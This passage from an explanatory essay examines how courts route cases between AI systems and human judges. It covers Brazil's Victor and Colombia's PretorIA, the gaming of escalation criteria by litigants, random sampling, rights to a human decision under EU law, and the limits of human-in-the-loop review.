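Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in types of case where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was little growth in patents and other specialised fields. In cases brought without lawyers, the average number of docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in the first 180 days also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3 by mid-2025. The average for represented cases rose too, from 18.2 to 22.5.

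Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample contains too few complaints by people without lawyers, so the true share may be higher. Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because everyone got the tools at about the same time. But the timing, the kinds of case and the text all fit that explanation.

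Easier filing doesn't seem to have brought in much weaker claims. Among the new cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, compared with about 60% before, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. However, a classifier trained on older outcomes would start by rating the new cases as likely to lose. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a finding that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

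By making legal writing cheap, AI can supply the missing argument for someone like the tenant with an honest score of 8, but also for thousands of others. Suppose 50 tenants a year used to ask a court to abandon a rule, and five had a serious case. If AI raises the number of requests to 4,000 and the number of serious ones to ten, judges could find twice as many good challenges, but the share of requests that are serious would fall from 10% to 0.25%. Judges could then infer almost nothing about whether a case is serious from the mere fact that a tenant made a request.

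Shared tools may also be making cases more uniform, which Shah and Levy plan to investigate. If they are, a distance score will be less useful for spotting unusual cases, since an odd grievance and a common one could be written in the same polished prose. Meanwhile, the extra work gives courts a stronger reason to automate. Shah and Levy suggest that courts may need a new lower tier that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI.

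### Should the criteria be secret?

A court could try to stop gaming by keeping its escalation criteria secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule from its results. They accept that some classifiers may perform well only if kept secret, but transparency is often desirable and sometimes legally required.

Keeping the rule secret would also give companies that file many cases an unfair advantage over tenants. Suppose the rule sends an eviction to a judge if the claim cites at least a certain number of precedents, somewhere between 1 and 128. A company that files hundreds of evictions can vary the number and see which cases go to a judge. By halving the remaining range each time, it can find the cut-off in seven cases. Real criteria would be harder to work out, but the company could largely do so within a few years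 because it has hundreds of results to learn from, while a tenant has one.

The court could reveal part of the rule, for example by publishing several possible thresholds without saying which one it uses. *Bayesian Strategic Classification (2024)* proves that choosing the best set of rules to reveal in this way is NP-hard in general. A court could still find a sensible set by trial and error, but a tenant might reasonably object to having to guess what she must show to have a judge decide her case.

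I think it is better to judge a criterion by what a party has to do to meet it. If the court announces that it escalates long filings or unusual vocabulary, parties who want a judge will write longer filings with more unusual words. If it announces that it escalates any case in which a party names a precedent, explains why that precedent is wrong and points to a conflicting decision, those parties will have to make an argument worth hearing. The court can safely publish criteria like this one. It should probably drop criteria like length and vocabulary, since publishing them makes them worthless and hiding them favours repeat players.

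The old three-judge rule was a published criterion of this sort, and the lawyers in *Briggs* openly satisfied it by refiling. The rule burdened judges even when using it required someone to write a serious constitutional complaint. Under a similar rule today, courts would have to handle complaints that take almost no effort to write.

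## How do the top courts of Brazil and Colombia sort their cases by machine?

The top courts of Brazil and Colombia receive enormous numbers of filings. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court developed Victor to match appeals with constitutional questions it has already identified, and Colombia's Constitutional Court developed PretorIA to help its staff find rulings worth reviewing. Human judges have already decided all of these cases at least once, so a machine doesn't make the final decision in a case that is missed. But the court best placed to change the constitutional rule never gives that case a full hearing.

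### Brazil's general repercussion rule

Most constitutional disputes between private parties reach Brazil's Supreme Federal Court through an extraordinary appeal. Since 2007, the person appealing has had to show that the case has "general repercussion", meaning it raises an economic, political, social or legal question that matters beyond the parties. The court can refuse a question on this ground only if eight of its eleven justices agree.

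The court calls each question a theme and gives it a number. Theme 6, for example, is about whether the state must supply expensive medicines to seriously ill people who can't afford them. If a theme has general repercussion, the court decides the question once and lower courts apply the answer to similar cases. If it doesn't, similar appeals normally fail too. One human decision can settle thousands of cases if someone matches them to the right theme.

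That matching is slow. According to Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020), in *VICTOR*, the court received about 42,000 cases every six months and people spent 22,000 hours sorting them, or about half an hour per case.

### From scanned pages to a theme

The University of Brasília team published a dataset of 45,532 appeals containing 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages. Many of the pages are scans with stamps, stains and handwritten notes.

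The software first checks whether a file contains usable text. If the file contains only images, or its text is too garbled, the software uses optical character recognition to convert the pages into text. It then drops very common words, reduces the others to their stems, and turns each reference to a statute into a single term, so "Lei 11.419" becomes "LEI_11419".

A second program identifies the type of each page, such as the appeal itself, the decision under appeal or a court order. It reads only about the first 500 words. Its average F1 score was 70.6 out of 100, which rose to 75.1 when it also used the neighbouring pages. These help because a page from an appeal usually follows another page from the same appeal.

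To find the theme, the software counts the words in the appeal and gives more weight to those that are rare in other appeals. It then runs 29 classifiers, one for each of the 28 most frequent themes and one, labelled 0, for all the remaining themes. Each classifier produces a score, and the appeal gets every label that scores at least 0.5, so it can have several themes or none.

The best of the three methods that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested combines 500 small decision trees for each label. On the full dataset, it had an average F1 score of 88.4. The table shows some of the individual scores:

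| Label | Subject | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All remaining themes | 90.7 |
| 6 | Expensive medicines | 77.8 |
| 339 | Whether a court gave adequate reasons | 74.5 |
| 800 | Appeals from small-claims courts | 98.7 |
| 810 | Interest and inflation adjustments on the state's court debts | 95.3 |

Theme 339 is probably difficult because people can complain about a court's reasoning in any kind of dispute, so the files share little vocabulary. The team randomly split the appeals into training and test sets, so the scores don't show how well the classifiers would handle appeals from later years.

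When the team removed certificates and other miscellaneous pages, the overall F1 score, weighted by how common each theme was, fell from 90.3 to 84.6. The court's experts had expected these pages to be of little use for finding the theme. For Theme 660, which covers certain complaints about due process, the score fell from 86.1 to 33.8, although there were only 49 test cases. This suggests that the classifier identifies themes partly by the kind of paperwork that comes with them. If so, it could mistake a new constitutional question for a known theme because the attachments are similar.

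### No label for a new question

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also report the score of a baseline that gave every appeal the label 0. We can calculate from that score that slightly more than half of the appeals had that label. The theme numbers in the data go up to 975, so label 0 probably covers hundreds of less common themes.

An appeal that raises a question the court has never considered has no label of its own either. At best, it gets a 0, the same label as appeals about uncommon but settled themes. A 0 means that the appeal matches none of the 28 labelled themes, which is much less useful to someone looking for new law than knowing that it matches none of the themes the court has recognised. Even if every recognised theme had a label, the system could only show that nothing matched. A person would still have to read the appeal to determine whether it raised a new question, and then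 put that question into words.

The best version of the classifier also ignored any word that appeared in fewer than 10% of the documents. This makes sense for identifying common themes, but if lawyers start using a new term for a right that courts have not yet recognised, the classifier can't use that term until it is fairly common.

A challenge to an existing theme is even harder to detect. Suppose a patient asks the state to pay for a gene therapy and argues that the court's rule on expensive medicines is wrong. The classifier might give Theme 6 a score of 0.93 and label 0 a score of 0.05. Theme 6 is the correct label, because the appeal is about expensive medicines. But a match is normally a reason to apply the court's existing rule, and the output doesn't distinguish this patient from one who accepts that rule.

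Theme labels go out of date more slowly than predictions of who will win, though. If the court changes its answer to the question in Theme 6, the same appeals still belong to that theme.

The effect of a match also depends on the theme. Under Theme 800, the court presumes that appeals from small-claims courts lack general repercussion. Matching an appeal to this theme therefore counts against hearing it, even though small disputes can raise important legal questions.

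### Victor today and the tools that followed

Victor suggests themes, but it can't decide whether a new question has general repercussion, because that takes a vote of the justices. The court doesn't seem to publish how often its staff accept or correct Victor's suggestions, so it is hard to tell how much they rely on it in 2026. If every file recorded what Victor had suggested, a party could at least see that software had helped to match the appeal to a theme and could argue that the match was wrong.

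The court has since introduced other tools. RAFA 2030, launched in 2022, labels cases according to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. VitórIA, launched in 2023, groups cases on similar subjects. MARIA, launched in December 2024, uses generative AI to draft texts such as case reports and summaries of decisions.

VitórIA is the most relevant to finding new questions, because it can group appeals without a list of themes. If 300 appeals about a new tax arrive, the software could group them before anyone has given the question a number, and a person could then decide whether it deserved a theme. This works much better for new mass disputes than for the first case of its kind, which has nothing to be grouped with. A challenge to an old rule would also tend to end up among the routine cases about that rule, as the eviction did in the example of distance scores.

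### How Colombia selects tutela rulings

In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through a procedure called a *tutela*, and the judge has ten days to rule. Every tutela ruling eventually goes to the Constitutional Court, which chooses a few to review and uses them to develop the law on fundamental rights.

*PretorIA y la automatización del procesamiento de causas de derechos humanos* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) reports that Colombia's Constitutional Court received 620,242 tutela files in 2019 and issued 404 judgments from them. That is about one judgment for every 1,535 files, though a single judgment can cover several files.

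The number of tutelas reaching the court each day rose from about 2,400 in 2019 to 5,000 in early 2026, according to Universidad del Rosario (2026). The 2019 figure fits the annual total only if it counts working days. Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the court's president put the number at 5,600 a day and estimated that clearing the backlog would take until 2028.

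Two judges, drawn by lot each month, form a selection chamber that decides which rulings the court will review. Corte Constitucional (2022) is one of their orders, signed by two named judges and covering a numbered range of files. The judges can't read everything themselves. At 5,600 files a day and 20 working days a month, they would receive 112,000 files. If they split these and spent one minute on each, each judge would need about 930 hours.

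Most files therefore depend on a first screening. Staff in the judges' offices, many of them law students, write short structured summaries and use them to preselect cases for the chamber.

The court's rules, set out in Corte Constitucional (2025), list criteria for selection. The "objective" ones are:

- the need to make case law consistent
- a novel matter
- the need to rule on a particular line of case law
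- the need to clarify the content and scope of a fundamental right
- a possible failure to follow the court's precedent

Other criteria include the urgency of protecting someone's rights, the fight against corruption and serious harm to public funds. The list isn't exhaustive, and nobody has a right to have their case selected.

The list is useful because it includes criteria besides "novel matter." A tutela like *Brown* might not count as novel, but it could qualify because the court needed to reconsider a line of case law. The last criterion can also help, since it makes a ruling a candidate for review when a lower judge refuses to follow a precedent they consider unjust. It does not cover rulings in which the judge follows such a precedent reluctantly.

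The rules also let the chamber select cases because they reflect a structural problem or a systematic violation of rights. This partly addresses Crootof's worry that common injustices don't look like outliers, since the fact that an injustice is common can be a reason to review it.

### From Prometea to PretorIA

The Colombian court's first experiment, between November 2018 and January 2019, used Prometea, a system from Argentina. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires were already using it to draft legal opinions based on the solutions in similar past cases. According to GECTI (2021), a document from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Prometea used machine learning at the Colombian court to suggest a group of cases for urgent attention.

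In that trial, Prometea went through 2,016 rulings and suggested 32 as the most urgent, according to its developers, whom Saavedra and Upegui cite. The developers advertised that this took two minutes. These figures don't measure how many urgent cases Prometea missed among the other 1,984.

The court then worked with the same developers on a different system, PretorIA, which it presented in July 2020. PretorIA dropped Prometea's main function, prediction. It labels rulings with categories that the court's staff have defined, and uses the labels in three ways:

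- a summary sheet lists the categories found in a ruling
- a search page lets staff combine categories with ordinary words
- statistics show how often each category occurs

As of December 2020, PretorIA labelled rulings using rules written by staff, rather than learning its categories from examples. The rules were based on keywords, sentence patterns and the relations between them. For instance, a rule might apply the label "treatment refused" if a passage in a ruling contains both a medical treatment and a phrase of refusal, unless the passage describes an earlier case. Such rules take a long time to write, but people can read them to see why a ruling got its label.

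Rules like these can't directly detect that a case raises a new question, because staff can write rules only for patterns they have thought of. A ruling on a new question may therefore get labels only for its familiar parts. In a dispute over an experimental therapy for a child, PretorIA might apply the labels "health", "child" and "treatment refused" but have no category for the question that makes the case new.

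The statistics may be more useful for finding legal change. If one insurer's refusals triple in a year, staff can see the increase even though each ruling looks routine, and the chamber can select a case under the rule on structural problems. The court would still have to recognise that the refusals were unjust, because many similar rulings might only mean that a sound rule applies to many people.

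### PretorIA's results and its status in 2026

The court's technical team told Saavedra and Upegui that it would compare PretorIA's labels with those people had given about 2,500 rulings, and would label new batches regularly. This is a sensible test that could show when the rules no longer fit the language of recent rulings. No accuracy figure seems to be public. Universidad del Rosario cites large time savings from Prometea, such as preparing tender documents in one minute instead of 90, but those come from prosecutors in Buenos Aires doing different work.

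As of December 2020, the court had not started using PretorIA but planned to introduce it in 2021. It is probably in use now. The 2025 rules allow staff to use data from the court's "technological tools" when they preselect cases, though the articles on selection don't mention PretorIA. In July 2026, Universidad del Rosario described PretorIA in the present tense as supporting the selection process.

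That article has to be read with some care because the university helped develop the system. It quotes the dean of the university's law school as saying that PretorIA selects cases according to the judge's criteria without replacing the judge's decision. This gives the software a larger role than Saavedra and Upegui describe. The system may have changed since 2020, or the dean may have been speaking imprecisely. Publicity for the Prometea trial caused similar confusion in 2019, when it gave the impression that the court already had a finished system.

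### Citizen requests and insistence

A Colombian tutela can reach the selection chamber even if staff or software passed over it in the first filter. Any citizen can ask the chamber, within a set period, to consider a ruling, and the chamber must do so. But it doesn't have to explain a refusal. Its monthly order counts as the answer to every request, including those about cases the order doesn't mention.

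If the chamber leaves a case out, certain officials can "insist" that it look again. They have 15 calendar days after notice of the order. Under Corte Constitucional's 2025 rules, the people and bodies with this power are:

- any permanent judge of the Constitutional Court
- the Inspector General
- the Ombudsman
- the National Agency for the Legal Defence of the State

The court publishes the text of every insistence. The chamber can still refuse, and nobody can appeal.

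Insistence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the same filter. The two judges in the chamber don't select a case if they disagree about it, but a single colleague who thinks a precedent is wrong can bring back a case they passed over. An insistence that arrives late in the month may also go to the next month's chamber, which usually has two different judges.

Access to this route is unequal, however. A private person can only ask one of the officials to insist, and the official is free to decline, while the state has its own agency among the officials who can insist. In one case that Saavedra and Upegui reproduce from a 2020 selection order, that agency insisted on behalf of the public pension fund, the kind of repeat player that Galanter described. The fund was challenging a decision of the country's highest administrative court.

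Anyone can send a citizen request, but language models could make these requests as easy to write as other filings. If most of the people who file the 5,600 tutelas a day also sent a request, the chamber would need another way to filter the requests.

### What the two courts automate

The two systems automate different parts of the sorting:

| | Brazil | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | Suggested themes for each appeal | Labels, summary sheets, search results and statistics |
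| How it works | Classifiers learn from appeals that already have themes | Staff write the rules (as of 2020) |
| Who decides | Justices vote on general repercussion | Two judges select rulings, and a panel of the court normally reviews them |
| What happens to a new question | It gets label 0, a familiar theme or no label | It gets familiar labels or none, and a person has to notice it |

Both courts leave the legal decision to people. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a tutela in which an appeal judge had put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in the ruling. The court concluded that the right to a proper judge requires a human one, and that the current legal system doesn't allow for a machine judge (Corte Constitucional, 2024). The decision protects people from automated rulings, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will read a particular file during selection.

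Colombia's arrangement is better suited than Brazil's to finding cases that should change the law, because its criteria include reconsidering case law and people outside the first filter can bring back a case that was left out. Brazil's system, Victor, has the narrower task of matching cases to themes. It may well save more time, because the correct theme often determines what happens to a case next. For the same reason, relying on a match is more dangerous when a party is challenging the court's existing answer.

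Neither court seems to have measured how many important cases its sorting misses. Victor's published scores measure how often the theme it assigns to an appeal matches the existing label, and PretorIA's planned tests compare its labels with those assigned by people. A system could score perfectly on either test and still miss every case that ought to change the law.

Colombia has some of the data for a rough estimate of missed cases. When the chamber selects a case after an insistence, the court in effect accepts that the case was worth hearing although the process first left it out. Researchers could count these cases and check whether PretorIA's labels had given staff any reason to notice them. The count would be a minimum, because it would leave out every case that no official noticed. It would also combine the software's misses with those of the staff and judges, unless the court had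 recorded what each of them saw.

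## What else can bring a missed case before a human judge?

A detector scores one case at a time, so an ordinary-looking case stays with the machine however many others resemble it. A court could instead pick cases at random, let a party ask for a judge, or look for signs of trouble across a group of cases. European law already gives people a limited right to a human decision. Random selection and group checks are proposals here, and the numbers that illustrate them are invented.

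### Drawing cases by lot

Suppose judges decide a random 1% of the cases that the router would otherwise leave with the machine. If 200 tenants a year bring broken-stair claims, the chance that a judge sees at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A case with no others like it has only a 1% chance. The chance of seeing at least one case from a group depends heavily on the size of the group:

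| Similar cases in a year | Judges draw 1% | Judges draw 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore best at finding bad rules that hurt many people, the kind Crootof feared a search for outliers would miss. They are poor at finding a rare test case. Kansas courts heard about a dozen suits over school segregation between 1881 and 1949, and a random check of 1% of cases would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them.

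The judge also has to notice the problem. If a judge who gets a broken-stair case has a one-in-ten chance of questioning the rule, the chance that anyone questions it that year falls from 87% to 18%. It would help to withhold the machine's draft and ask the judge in every drawn case whether the rule still makes sense. Trial judges would also need a way to refer the question to a court with the power to overrule.

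For a court with 100,000 cases, a 1% draw is 1,000 files. Screening them at 20 minutes each would take about 330 hours, a fifth of a judge's working year. Giving each a four-hour hearing would take well over two working years.

The same draw produces fair data for testing the router. It avoids the selective labels problem because every case has a known chance of being read by a human. Suppose the machine decides 90,000 cases, and judges review a random 900 of them and find three that the router should have escalated. The best estimate is that the router missed 300 in total, but with so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 880. Even if the judges had found none, the court couldn't rule out 300 misses. A sample of this size can show that a router misses thousands of cases, but it is too small to show whether the router misses ten landmark cases.

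A court could sample at a higher rate where it expects more missed cases, such as by randomly picking 5% of the cases in which someone asks to overrule a precedent and 1% of the rest. To keep its estimates unbiased, it would count each sampled case from the first group as 20 cases and each from the second as 100.

Many people will dislike a lottery in which one tenant gets a judge and her neighbour, with the same claim, doesn't. Courts that assign judges at random already let luck decide which judge hears a case, but not whether a human hears it at all. The unfairness is worst if the drawn case leads the judge to overturn a rule after the neighbour has lost under it. The court could reopen recent cases decided under that rule, though this would make its judgments somewhat less final. At least no one can influence the draw by rewording a filing, although a landlord can still settle once a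 case is drawn.

### Huq's case against a general right

A right to a human decision would let the person affected choose to have a human judge decide their case. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

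The wider effects include the development of the law. Huq argues that engineers must fully specify the goal of a machine-learning tool, whereas a human can work with a goal that lawmakers left partly open and so help to update the law. But he thinks this supports using human judges in particular places rather than giving everyone a right to one, and that other institutions might update the law instead. He also objects to protecting a public interest through the "happenstance" of which individuals press their claims, and suggests frequent auditing as another way to guard against complacent reliance on machines.

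This objection is strong in the broken-stair example. The tenant wants compensation, and whether she asks for a judge has little to do with whether the rule needs a judge's review. Huq also doubts that scattered individuals can use such a right to correct an imbalance of power. The NAACP showed that an organisation can turn individual claims into a collective challenge, but the campaign took two decades and a staff of lawyers.

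Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means more than statistical calibration, including sound training data and respect for due process, privacy and equality. But this right might not help the broken-stair tenant, because a machine can meet all these requirements and still apply a bad rule to her case.

However, Huq mainly discusses high-volume predictions, such as those used in bail and welfare. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and he says many of the questions courts now decide have one. His article therefore gives little support to leaving the broken-stair rule to a machine, and more to protecting legal change by some means other than an individual right.

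### What European law requires

A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automated profiling, but Huq found little sign that it or a later EU directive had much practical effect.

The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

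A country that wanted an automated court would presumably pass such a law, so its legislature would largely decide when a losing party could go before a human judge. The GDPR also doesn't cover criminal investigations, which fall under other rules, and Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that owns flats couldn't invoke it.

Huq reads Article 22 as an opt-out. But *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in principle in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A prohibition protects people even if they never object, which matters for those who don't know their rights.

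The article may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that these would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that kept the prohibition. Member states agreed on a negotiating position in October, but talks couldn't begin until the European Parliament had also agreed on one, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

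The EU's AI Act regulates the software instead. It classifies systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't have the force of an article.

Whether a router counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence the outcome. In one European Commission example, a court's software searches past decisions for similar cases and suggests text for the ruling. The whole system is high-risk, although one preparatory function could qualify for an exemption by itself. By that reasoning, a router attached to software that decides cases would probably be high-risk, since its output determines whether a judge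 considers the case.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. High-risk systems must, however, allow for human oversight. Barczentewicz reports that a deal reached in May 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

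### Who would ask for a judge?

A right to a human judge would work best for planned test cases. The NAACP's lawyers would certainly have used it in *Brown*, which a random draw of 1% of cases would have had a 99% chance of missing. Clarence Gideon, who had no lawyer to advise him when he insisted on being given one, would probably have used it too.

A tenant who thinks the rule is settled has much less reason to ask for a human judge. If human hearings take longer or cost more, people who need money quickly will accept the machine's answer. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" for the advantage elites have when they can get human attention while others have to deal with machines. Even a free right to a human hearing could create this kind of advantage if only people with lawyers know when to use it.

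If requesting a human hearing is free, most people who lose an automated decision have little reason not to request one. If 20,000 of the parties in 100,000 cases did so and each hearing took an hour, the hearings would occupy about 12 judges for a year and cancel much of the saving from automation. A fee would reduce the number of requests, but it would also discourage poor litigants, including some with serious grounds for challenging the decision.

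Asking a party to give a reason might sort the requests better than charging a fee. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to general regulation. A tenant who contests a decision can say that the machine misread the lease or that the broken-stair rule is wrong. The court could send the first complaint to any available judge and the second to a judge with the power to change the rule.

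Without such a path, the right may achieve little, because a trial judge bound by precedent would still have to rule against her. Colombia's insistence procedure partly avoids this problem by letting officials put a case back before the constitutional court.

*A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public may eventually stop preferring human decisions and call for decisions by AI instead. If most people came to prefer AI, organised challengers could still use the right to a human judge, but it would bring in fewer of the ordinary cases through which the law gradually changes.

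### Signals from many cases

A court can also monitor rules instead of cases, by counting how often parties ask it to abandon each rule. Suppose four parties a year usually ask the court to abandon the broken-stair rule, and one year twelve do. If requests arrive independently at the usual rate, the chance of twelve or more in a year is about 0.1%. A court that monitored 500 such rules would get a false alarm about once every two years, which is manageable.

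Unlike a distance score, the count doesn't rate repeated challenges as routine. Once the count triggers an alarm, the court could send every new broken-stair case to a judge until someone reconsiders the rule. A landlord who wanted to protect the rule would then have to settle every one of those cases.

Counting requests takes little effort and can reveal both an organised campaign and a common grievance. But it misses the first challenge to a rule, and it would have missed *Erie*, where neither party asked for the change. People can also use language models to produce requests in bulk, so a court would do better to count distinct arguments or conflicting rulings than filings. Even a genuine rise in requests may mean only that many people dislike a sound rule, as tenants who owe rent may dislike having to pay it, so a person would still need to read the arguments.

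Disagreement among models could be another signal. Suppose three models each decide all of a court's 200 broken-stair cases every year, and the number on which they disagree rises from 4 one year to 16 the next. A single disagreement means little, but chance alone would rarely produce such a rise. It could reflect new arguments in the files or an upgrade to one of the models. To tell these apart, the court could run last year's files through this year's models. If they disagree as often on those files as on this year's, the rise probably came from a change in the models rather than in the cases.

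This signal is likely to be weak, because models with similar training often make the same mistakes. Disagreement between judges and the machine in randomly drawn cases would be better evidence. If judges ruled for the tenant in six of 20 such cases under a rule where tenants had almost always lost, the court would have a good reason to review the rule. The court could also pool requests for a human decision, since a sudden rise under one rule might reveal a problem that isn't clear from any single request.

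AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for unemployment benefits. Software would recommend a ruling, a human referee would review it, and the state agency would investigate whenever the referee disagreed. If the agency recorded which rule each disagreement concerned, it could notice a pattern that no single referee would see.

### How much does the human add?

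The Nevada plan also shows why a human in the loop may contribute little. It was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which leaves the referee little time to examine a transcript and the evidence. A referee who disagrees with the software also has to revise the document and set off an investigation, rather than just sign. These pressures might lead even a conscientious referee to let doubtful recommendations through.

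Article 22 has a similar weakness. Under official guidance, it doesn't apply to decisions that receive "meaningful" human review, but Huq notes that the GDPR doesn't specify how to assess the quality of a review. An agency might therefore satisfy the law by adding a reviewer who almost never changes anything. That reviewer may also take the blame for a bad decision that the machine effectively made.

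Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts", from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. He proposes involving people before, after and above the loop, as well as in it. For a court, that could mean having people set the escalation criteria, hear challenges to machine decisions, and monitor results across many cases.

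In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), De Oliveira argues that a court's authority depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. On this view, it isn't enough for a judge to sign a machine's draft after a quick look, so automation would save much less.

The criticism applies most strongly to routine approval of drafts. In 2020, Huq found no strong evidence that people rely too much on machine-learning tools, and later studies of bail and sentencing found that judges often overrode such tools. A judge who hears a randomly drawn case from the beginning also does a different job from a referee who approves recommendations all day. But judges doing random checks would end up doing the referee's job if the court gave them the machine's draft and five minutes per file.

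A court could measure how carefully its judges screen files by adding test files that contain a known error or a serious challenge to a rule. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. If the judges noticed only a third of the planted challenges, the court's count of missed cases would probably be much too low.

How the court distributes the drawn cases also matters. One judge who hears fifty broken-stair cases in a year is much more likely to notice the pattern than fifty judges who each hear one and may treat the result as an isolated misfortune.
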